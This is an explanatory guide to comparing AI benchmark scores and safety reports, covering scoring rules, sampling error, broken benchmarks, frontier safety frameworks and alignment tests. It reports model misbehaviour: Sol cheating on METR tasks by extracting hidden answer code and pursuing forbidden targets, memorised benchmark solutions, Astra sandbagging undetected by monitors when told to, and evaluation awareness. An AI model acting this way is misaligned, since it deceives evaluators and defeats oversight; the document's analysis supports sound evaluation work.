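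OpenAI's launch page reports the best result at any effort setting, which shows what each model can do at its best but not what the result cost. It also slightly overstates performance, because the highest of several noisy results is likely to be a lucky one. Cost can change which model a buyer chooses. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 reached 20.6% at about $72 per task, while GPT-5.5 reached 13.0% at about $25. GPT-5.5 gained almost nothing when the testers raised its limit from 150 steps to 500, so spending more on it would not have closed the gap.

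A test limit may barely affect one model but greatly lower another's score. OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from software flaws found between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%, but Sol had often reached the benchmark's limit of 300 turns. At similar settings, when it hit fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%. OpenAI put the 5.5% in its table and the 11.5% in a footnote. Astra's score is about seven times Sol's lower score and a little over three times its higher one.

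A benchmark's budget can also change over time. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) on FrontierMath, because models were increasingly running out. Epoch reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models, so a chart that includes older models may mix scores from two budgets.

### Scoring rule

The OSWorld 2.0 scores differ most because of how the testers counted success. Each task has a list of checks, about 27 on average, and the agent's score on task *i*, written *s*ᵢ, runs from 0 to 1. With *N* tasks, there are two natural ways to sum up:

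Full completion = 100 × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1) / *N*

Partial credit = 100 × (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *N*, where the sum runs over all *N* tasks

An agent that passed 26 of 27 equally weighted checks on every task would score 96% by partial credit and 0% by full completion. Opus 4.8 scored 54.8% by partial credit and 20.6% by full completion in the same run. Astra's 72.6% is a partial-credit score, so the closest comparison is with Opus 4.8's 54.8%, though the two scores come from different sets of tasks. OpenAI's launch page does not give a full-completion score for Astra.

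The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 on partial credit, by 49.5% to 48.9%, but lost on full completion, by 13.0% to 18.2%. Full completion is the better guide for someone who wants to hand over a job without checking it, while partial credit is more useful for judging whether an agent could save time for a person who finishes the work.

Scoring is harder when a model cheats. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to estimate this for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

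| How METR treated cheating | Sol's estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR normally counts cheating as failure, so the 11.3-hour figure is the most comparable with its earlier results. But a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and the more often it cheats, the more this rule understates its ability. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding those attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks, which matter most for an estimate of this length. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

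### Attempts and testers

A model usually scores higher when it is allowed four attempts at a task instead of one. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Sol solved 55.9% in one attempt and 68.7% within four. Comparing Astra's four-attempt score with Sol's one-attempt score would increase the gap from 32 points, when both models get one attempt, to 43.

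There is no reliable way to convert between a single-attempt score and a score that counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance *p* of solving a task, and each try is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. If *p* were 55.9% for every task, Sol would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It solved far fewer because its failures clustered on the same tasks, where trying again helped little.

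Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) is a good example of keeping a benchmark score separate from results obtained under other conditions. The benchmark has 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and each model gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. Astra solved two, or 3%. Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, after which Astra had solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of more than $220,000. Epoch published those results separately and stated that they were not a benchmark score.

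Who runs a test matters partly because the tester chooses all the settings above. Epoch's FrontierMath scores have differed from OpenAI's own, and Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, allowed more computing, or run a different subset of the problems. Outside testers also have technical problems that developers can avoid. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025, errors connecting to xAI's service affected eight of the 48 problems, and Epoch generally had to mark such answers wrong.

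Developers have to make awkward choices when they test rivals' models. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. When the provider's safeguards made Fable 5.1 refuse a question, Claude Opus 5 answered instead, so Fable's score of 58.1% includes answers from both models.

A developer may also have seen the questions. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems and solutions, though Epoch AI holds some back. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on the original Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the 20 it did not. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but both groups are small.

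Outside testers can check their setup by first reproducing a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, used OpenAI's own coding tool to reproduce the figures OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark. If the figures match, a gap between that model and a rival is less likely to come from a fault in the setup.

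### Sampling error

Even under identical conditions, some of the difference between two scores is luck. Take an invented example in which model A solves 132 of 200 tasks (66%) and model B solves 116 (58%). For two independent runs, the 95% margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √[ *p*ₐ(1 − *p*ₐ)/*n* + *p*ᵦ(1 − *p*ᵦ)/*n* ]

= 1.96 × √[ (0.66 × 0.34)/200 + (0.58 × 0.42)/200 ] ≈ 0.095

Here *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the two scores and *n* is the number of tasks. The lead is 8 points, plus or minus about 9.5, so the interval runs from roughly −1.5 to 17.5 and includes zero. Two equally good models would differ by 8 points or more about one time in ten.

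That calculation treats the models as if each had faced its own 200 tasks. If both faced the same ones, a tester can do better by comparing them task by task. Tasks that both models solve, or both fail, add nothing to the difference, so only the disagreements count. Suppose both models solve 108 tasks, A alone solves 24, B alone solves 8, and both fail the other 60. The totals are still 132 and 116. With *b* for the tasks only A solves and *c* for those only B solves, the margin is:

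1.96 × √[ *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n* ] / *n*

= 1.96 × √[ 32 − 16²/200 ] / 200 ≈ 0.054

The lead is now 8 points, give or take 5.4, so the interval no longer includes zero. Pairing narrows the margin of error because models tend to fail the same tasks. If A's and B's successes overlapped only as much as chance would predict, the margin would go back to 9.5. Readers need the results for each task to use this method, but launch pages usually give only totals.

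Scores on small benchmarks have wide margins of error. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Pro at 19% (±6%) on the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4. With 48 problems, that ±6% is one standard error, so the 95% margin is about 11 points either way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro once set the record with 13%, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and adds that the lead was not statistically significant, a caveat few launch announcements include.

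A larger test reduces only this kind of error. If the harness gives one model an advantage, running 2,000 tasks instead of 200 will make the measured difference more precise but won't remove the bias.

### Faulty and contaminated tests

Two scores can pass every check above and still mislead if the test itself is broken. SWE-bench Verified, for a time a standard measure of programming ability, has 500 problems from open-source software. In each, a model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. By early 2026, the best models had reached 80.9% and progress had slowed. In February, OpenAI investigated why.

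OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its older model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests were too narrow, accepting only one way of writing a correct solution. In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests were too broad, checking for features the description did not ask for.

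The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, so models scoring 80.9% had little room to improve without that knowledge.

OpenAI also found contamination. It used GPT-5 to prompt three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, for up to 15 turns to test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact code change after being shown a short piece of the description. Contamination does more damage to a comparison than a broken task does, because an impossible task holds every model back equally, while memorised answers favour whichever model was trained on more of them. A model that has memorised the original solution can also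 pass a test that would reject any other solution.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken. Reviewers using AI agents found 200 broken tasks, and human engineers found 249. This time the faults included tests lax enough to pass incomplete work.

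Before OpenAI reported problems with the benchmark, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had dropped it because some models copied solutions from the projects' edit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an independent audit that found 15 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That is lower than OpenAI's estimate of roughly 30%, but tasks can be broken in other ways besides being unsolvable.

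The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, sound tasks can account for only about 70 points, so at least ten points of that 80.3% came from broken tasks. Some of those points may reflect lax tests, and others lucky guesses or memorized solutions. A lead of a few points on this benchmark is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

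### Saturation and replacement

Tier 4 of FrontierMath stopped being a useful test because models solved it. The record rose from 13% for GPT-5 Pro to 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, both on the old version. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* that Astra had solved the last problem still unsolved by any AI, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

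OpenAI's table lists Fable 5.1 at 87.8% on the same test, almost ten points behind Astra. If both models were tested on the 41 unpublished problems, Astra solved 40 and Fable 5.1 solved 36. A four-problem lead is weak evidence of a real difference, and a better model could beat Astra by only one problem. The benchmark still separates these two models from much weaker ones, so whether it is saturated depends on which models are being compared.

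A harder test spreads models' scores out again. The strongest agents scored between 79% and 83% on the first OSWorld, whose typical task took a person about two minutes. The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes about 1.6 hours, and the models in the main results scored between 2.8% and 20.6%. No formula converts scores on one version into scores on the other, so the two sets can't be read as a single series. Opus 4.8's score fell from 83.5% to 20.6% because the test was harder, not because the model got worse. Campsie and colleagues argue that harder replacements for benchmarks help in general but interrupt comparisons between releases.

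A replacement benchmark can also be too hard. On FrontierMath Erdős, four of the five models scored zero, so the test cannot rank those four, and Astra leads only because it solved two problems.

The best way to compare scores across a change of benchmark is to run several older models on the new test before abandoning the old one. OpenAI did this to a limited extent when it ran Sol on the new ExploitBench. But this is expensive: Astra's single pass through the Erdős problems cost roughly $20,000, and few organisations will pay that for a model customers no longer use. Composite indices try to keep scores comparable across such changes by combining many benchmarks into one number, but they have problems of their own.

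### When unmatched scores are still useful

Developers have a reasonable case for using their own harnesses. OpenAI argued in July that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness made Sol look worse than it was. The harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. When OpenAI turned on those features, Sol's score on the public set rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output.

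ARC Prize replies that a plain harness, the same for every model, gives a fair comparison and exposes weaknesses that a tailored one would hide. Both arguments are sound, but for different purposes. Someone choosing between finished products should want each model tested with its maker's best tools, while someone asking how much of the ability lies in the model itself needs the common harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes both kinds of result. No comparison should give one model its own tools and its rivals the plain harness, but OpenAI did this in its launch table, five weeks after explaining how much those tools had helped Sol.

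Companies also have good reasons to write new tests. OpenAI built its recent version of ExploitBench because models might have learned about older flaws in training. Astra scored 100% on the original and 39.0% on the new version, while Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The models may have memorised the old answers, but the new flaws may also be harder to exploit, and OpenAI warns that some may not allow a full attack. Still, a company that kept using the old test for continuity would have learned nothing more from it.

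A score that isn't comparable with others can still show that a model can do something. Astra's solutions to the Erdős problems passed a computer check of the proofs, so they are correct whatever budget or harness produced them. A failure is much weaker evidence about what a model can do, because weak elicitation can cause it. One developer's scores can also show progress between its own models, even if they can't be compared with other companies' results. OpenAI scored Astra and Sol on the same OSWorld 2.0 tasks, with partial credit for both, so Astra's 72.6% was an improvement on Sol's 65.7%.

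Sometimes a reader can also tell which model a mismatch favors. Sol's best result on ARC-AGI-3, 38.3%, came from OpenAI's own harness and the public games. Astra got 62.7% with the plain harness and the hidden games. Those scores fail two of the checks, but both differences should have helped Sol, because OpenAI's harness tripled Sol's score and Sol had done better on the public games than on the hidden ones. Astra still scored much higher, so it is very probably better at these games.

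## Reading results on dangerous capabilities and alignment

A developer who uses a test score to claim that a model is safe to release has to decide who might do harm with it, how much the model would have to help them, and what score would be too high. Developers make these decisions differently, so two could get the same score on the same biology test and draw opposite conclusions.

### From threat model to release decision

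A safety argument usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route, and what an AI model would contribute. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives an invented example in which a small group with at most an undergraduate science education and about $15,000 tries to make a dangerous pathogen. It assumes that specialised laboratory technique would be a major barrier for this group, so a model that gave expert advice on technique would be a concern.

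The developer then needs a test of that ability, or of something close to it, and a comparison for interpreting the score. In another of the examples, the test uses multiple-choice questions about laboratory problems, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The developer commits in advance to treating any score below 60% as strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level ability, because multiple-choice questions are much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence of the ability, so the developer would need to test further.

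This test can show that a model isn't dangerous, but not that it is. Success on a very hard and realistic test, by contrast, is alarming, while failure may only mean that the testers didn't draw out the model's full ability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company uses such results to make decisions. The company first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, then decides whether the model has crossed the threshold or whether the company needs more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an outside assessment. If the model has crossed it, the group judges whether the planned safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars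 in damage. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a committee of the board oversees them.

The Safety Advisory Group weighs all the available evidence, including how reliable each test is, so even an outsider who knew every score would have to guess how the group had weighed them.

### "Below the threshold" and "cannot rule it out"

When a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold, as with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the evidence has not settled whether it has. Concluding that a model is below the threshold requires much better evidence, because the tests must be good enough to bring out the ability if the model has it. OpenAI treats any one-off measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

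Chance widens the gap between the two claims. Suppose the test above has 48 questions and a model answers 25 correctly, or 52%. Using the formula for a single score, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √[ (0.52 × 0.48)/48 ] ≈ 0.14

The model's underlying success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Its score is below 60%, but the result does not rule out an underlying rate above 60%. The whole range would fall below 60% only if the model answered 22 or fewer questions correctly.

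OpenAI changed its assessment of Astra's hacking ability twice in less than four weeks. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. By 18 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the threshold.

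By then OpenAI had direct evidence from expert-led assessments, in which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. In an automated test built on known flaws, it also found and used two unknown ones. These results are strong evidence because a model can't produce them by luck or by remembering answers. But one route to the Critical threshold requires this ability across "many" critical systems, and OpenAI describes only a few examples. The finding therefore still includes a judgement about how far the ability extends.

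### Thresholds that do not line up

The table compares some of the main thresholds. Its Meta wording comes from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which quotes a framework that Meta has since revised. Its Google DeepMind wording comes from a quotation in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company restated its Critical threshold for cybersecurity in nearly the same words in September 2026.

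| Area | Threshold | What the model must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | OpenAI, High | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process of making a regulated or new biological one without human intervention |
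| | Anthropic, CB-1 | Help with making known weapons |
| | Anthropic, CB-2 | Help with making novel weapons |
| Cybersecurity | OpenAI, High | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws |
| | OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal |
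| | Meta, "Cyber 1" | Automatically break into a well-protected corporate network from start to finish |
| AI research | OpenAI, High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| | Google DeepMind | Accelerate research and development substantially compared with historical rates |

In biology, OpenAI's High and Critical levels resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2, since both companies separate known weapons from new ones. But the levels differ for a model that could make a known biological weapon entirely by itself. OpenAI would call that model Critical, while it would seem to fall under Anthropic's CB-1 because the weapon is known. OpenAI also always measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. A company that used today's search engines and freely available models as the baseline would find that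 the same model helps less.

The cybersecurity thresholds are also hard to compare. Meta's describes a complete break-in to a network with up-to-date software and strong logins. A model could meet OpenAI's High threshold without managing that, because automating the discovery of useful flaws is enough. A model that met Meta's threshold would probably be at least High on OpenAI's scale. Whether it was Critical would depend on whether a well-run company network counts as a "hardened" target, which OpenAI's wording leaves unclear.

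Some risks have a threshold at one company and none at another. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list of areas for further research. It also removed persuasion from its framework and now handles it through other policies, while Google DeepMind's framework covers harmful manipulation. An OpenAI card may therefore lack a result on manipulation because of the company's choice of categories, and the gap is not evidence about the model.

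Even the same threshold can lead to different safeguards. OpenAI requires safeguards before release for models that reach its High threshold, and also during development for those that reach Critical. If a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI allows itself to relax its own. It must announce the change, judge that it adds little to the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues point out that several developers measure risk relative to competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry.

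A label such as High is therefore a poor basis for comparing two companies' models. It is safer to write out and compare who would do the harm under each threshold, what the model would do for them, what the target is and what the baseline is.

### STREAM as a checklist

A threshold is only as informative as the test results behind it. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM to specify what a report must state about each chemical or biological benchmark for an outsider to judge the result. They consulted 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups, which also work as a reading list for someone with a system card open:

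| Group | Criteria | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat the test relates to, the scores that would rule the ability in or out, and a sample question |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number and type of questions, who or what graded the answers, and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact model version, the safeguards that were on, and the methods used to get the best performance |
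| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, number of runs, margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human participants were and how they scored, or why there were none and what replaced them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, the evidence that would have overturned it, predictions for the near future, the time allowed for interpreting results, and any disagreements |

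No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum and nothing otherwise. Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if they give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and that body confirms this in the report.

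Like the documentation score from Mamirov and colleagues, STREAM grades what a developer discloses, so a badly designed test can still earn full marks. STREAM also covers only benchmarks. Studies of how much a model helps real people, and exercises in which experts attack the model, need further information.

STREAM counts only what appears in the document under review. If a benchmark's creators published scores for human experts but the developer left them out of its own report, the developer loses the points. This rule helps readers who open only one document, but it is harsher on companies that spread their evidence over several documents, as Google did with Argon's model card and its much longer safety report.

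### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report separately, and then all three settled disagreements together. Before finalising the results, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered objections. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so the study can't show whether people with no stake in the standard would grade the same way.

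In the o3 report, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by at least one developer, and eight were fully met. Much of what one developer left out was therefore the kind of information a competitor had already published.

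All three companies used versions of the same virology test, but they reported the results differently. Google DeepMind gave margins of error, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts, but none of them gave both.

Leaving out human experts' scores changed how Gemini 2.5 Pro's results looked. Google DeepMind compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, which made its progress on six tests look modest. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison isn't perfect, because the virology experts had taken a harder version of their test than the model had.

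The test format affected the o3 result too. OpenAI gave its models a version of the virology test with one correct option per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the nonprofit behind the test, later ran both models on a version that required selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden a real improvement in a dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report came out, but OpenAI could still have warned readers that the easier format might be reaching its limit.

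Seven of the criteria were not met by any company for any test. No company printed an example question, fully described its elicitation, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing one, so a reader can't tell whether the questions required recalling facts or planning. Developers have reason to be cautious, since questions can be hazardous and published ones can end up in training data. But a single redacted example would carry little risk, and OpenAI had published one in 2024.

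Reed and colleagues warn that three reports from one spring may not represent current practice, though they have the impression that reports have become more detailed. The 2026 documents partly support that impression. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic was open about the limits of its elicitation. In the Astra card, OpenAI printed 95% intervals beside its results on resistance to jailbreaks and explained that half the attacks came from an attacking model it had kept out of Astra's training. But in its September 2026 summary for Opus 5.5, Anthropic still did not say what result would have reversed its conclusion on novel weapons. That omission matters most when a model is close to the threshold, because readers then need to know how close it came.

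### How firm the commitments are

Comparing a model with a threshold is useful only if the developer has written the threshold clearly and doesn't quietly change it. Two studies suggest that developers often meet neither condition.

Stelling and colleagues, at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers each scored different criteria, and two others reviewed every score.

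| Developer | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A framework combining the best commitment from any developer on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them, and most kept wide discretion over major steps such as pausing development.

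The totals are low partly because companies are compared with nuclear operators, who have had decades to develop their methods. The grades measure what companies promise in writing, not what they do, and small gaps in the ranking mean little. Another project, AI Lab Watch, assessed more than frameworks and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic's 34% applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which version 3 replaced in February 2026.

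Zhu collected the public versions of these documents from the same twelve companies and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For every material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, would learn of it. Eight of the revisions came with an account he could test this way, and he found 392 material changes in them. The accounts omitted 118 of these changes entirely (30%) and mentioned another 134 only by general topic or without the substance. Counting both groups as "silent" gives 252, or 64%.

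| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, strengthened, added | Silent, counting vague mentions | Omitted entirely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47, 10, 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56, 4, 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30, 2, 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17, 7, 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6, 10, 11 | 48% | 11% |
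| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11, 13, 57 | 67% | 42% |

"Weakened" here includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Developers also added 173 new commitments, and if those count as changes, the weakened share falls to about 48%. Developers were more open about improvements. By the broader measure, 70% of weakened commitments were changed silently, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

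One of the changes makes thresholds harder to compare. Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research once referred to acceleration "(e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The company replaced this with "historical rates", which gives outsiders no number to check, though its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened". According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI went further and removed the specific capability thresholds in its draft framework from the final version. They also report that Grok 4's results on cyber tests exceeded the draft thresholds.

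The main weakness of Zhu's study is that no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first coding and the reliability checks, which is awkward because their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies under study. Zhu did review the disputed cases himself. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but much less on whether the developer had announced the change clearly or only vaguely, so the 30% is more reliable than the 64%. Anthropic also deserves some credit for publishing marked-up copies with every edit visible for five of its seven revisions, which the table doesn't show, though it didn't publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision.

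Version 2 of OpenAI's framework contains no standard for the safeguards on a Critical model. It requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified one, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI described those safeguards at some length, and it had paused some of Astra's training for two weeks while it strengthened them. But the only versions of the framework in Zhu's collection are the Beta and version 2, so outsiders had no written Critical standard to check the safeguards against.

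### Why alignment results compare worst

OpenAI called Astra its "most aligned model to date" in the same week that Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk when releasing Fable 5.1. Neither company was comparing its model with the other's, so readers can't conclude from these statements that Astra was better behaved than Fable 5.1.

OpenAI based its claim on two traits: respecting explicit safety restrictions and staying within the authorised scope. The results it cites compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, an automatic reviewer refuses to approve an action the model proposes, and the testers check whether the model stops, looks for a safer route or tries to get round the refusal. Astra never tried to get round it. In the ExploitGym-based test with planted targets, where both models ran without the usual safeguards, Sol pursued a forbidden target in 56% of runs and Astra in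 none.

A fall from 56% to zero is a large improvement on that test, but how much the zero means depends first on the number of runs. If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 3% after 100 clean runs and 0.03% after 10,000. A product that carries out millions of tasks could misbehave many times at either rate.

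OpenAI designed the planted-target test in response to the Hugging Face attack and also trained Astra particularly to stay within its scope. A model can learn to avoid one well-known kind of mistake without becoming more trustworthy in general. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to explain which tests it had built after training and how the planted-target test related to the training and the incident. OpenAI also added that an absence of failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

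Capability tests are easier to compare because developers roughly agree on what counts as success, such as exploiting a flaw. For alignment, each company invents its own situations, often involving its own products, to tempt a model into misbehaving. Anthropic tested whether Opus 4 would blackmail an engineer, while OpenAI tested how Astra reacts to a refusal from OpenAI's own review tool. Readers can't sensibly combine these results or compare their rates.

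The grader is another source of trouble. A long record of an agent's work needs a judgement about whether something in it was deceptive or out of bounds, and developers often leave that judgement to another AI model. Such graders miss some cases and raise false alarms in others. Suppose two companies each test their own model on 1,000 tasks:

| | Company X | Company Y |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with real misbehaviour | 1 | 4 |
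| Share of these the grader catches | 90% | 50% |
| Share of other tasks it flags by mistake | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Expected flags | 0.9 + 5.0 = 5.9 | 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0 |

Company Y's model misbehaves four times as often but gets about half as many flags. These numbers are invented, but they show why STREAM requires developers to name the grading model and state whether they checked it against people. The same questions apply to alignment tests. The grader can change even within one company. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should not generally compare safety scores from different cards. It updated some of Astra's alignment tests within three weeks of publishing the first results.

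Evaluation awareness may be the hardest of these problems to fix. A model that recognises a test can behave well during it, so a company that disguises its tests better may make its own model look worse than a rival's. OpenAI looks for signs of this in the reasoning its models write before they act. It calls reasoning about grading, reward or monitoring "metagaming", and it calls acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the result "oversight gaming". On 9 September, OpenAI revised this part of the card to stress that it counts only what the model writes down, and removed a chart comparing models.

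That limit matters particularly for Astra, because OpenAI found it better than Sol at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating there. If Astra mentions tests less often than Sol, it may detect them less often, or it may just write about them less. Counts of such mentions are therefore hard to compare between models that differ in how much they reveal in their written reasoning.

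The same weakness affects capability testing. OpenAI found, largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade its monitors, that the model could deliberately underperform without the monitors detecting it. This is not evidence that Astra hides its abilities unprompted, but it does mean that reading the model's reasoning is no longer enough to confirm that a low score reflects the model's real ability. For models that might underperform on purpose, the Preparedness Framework calls for either a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of their ability. A developer that reports such a model as below a threshold should state which of these it used.

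Alignment results also matter more than they used to. Once a model is capable enough to do serious damage by itself, part of the case for releasing it is that it won't try to. For Astra, OpenAI relied on alignment as well as on monitoring that can stop the model partway through a task. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposed working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company called them an aspiration and was still preparing a framework for them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, along with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. A published safety case would let outsiders see which alignment result the company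 was relying on and challenge the weakest step in the argument. Two companies' safety cases would still rest on different tests unless someone ran the same tests on both models.

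## Weighing an outside evaluation

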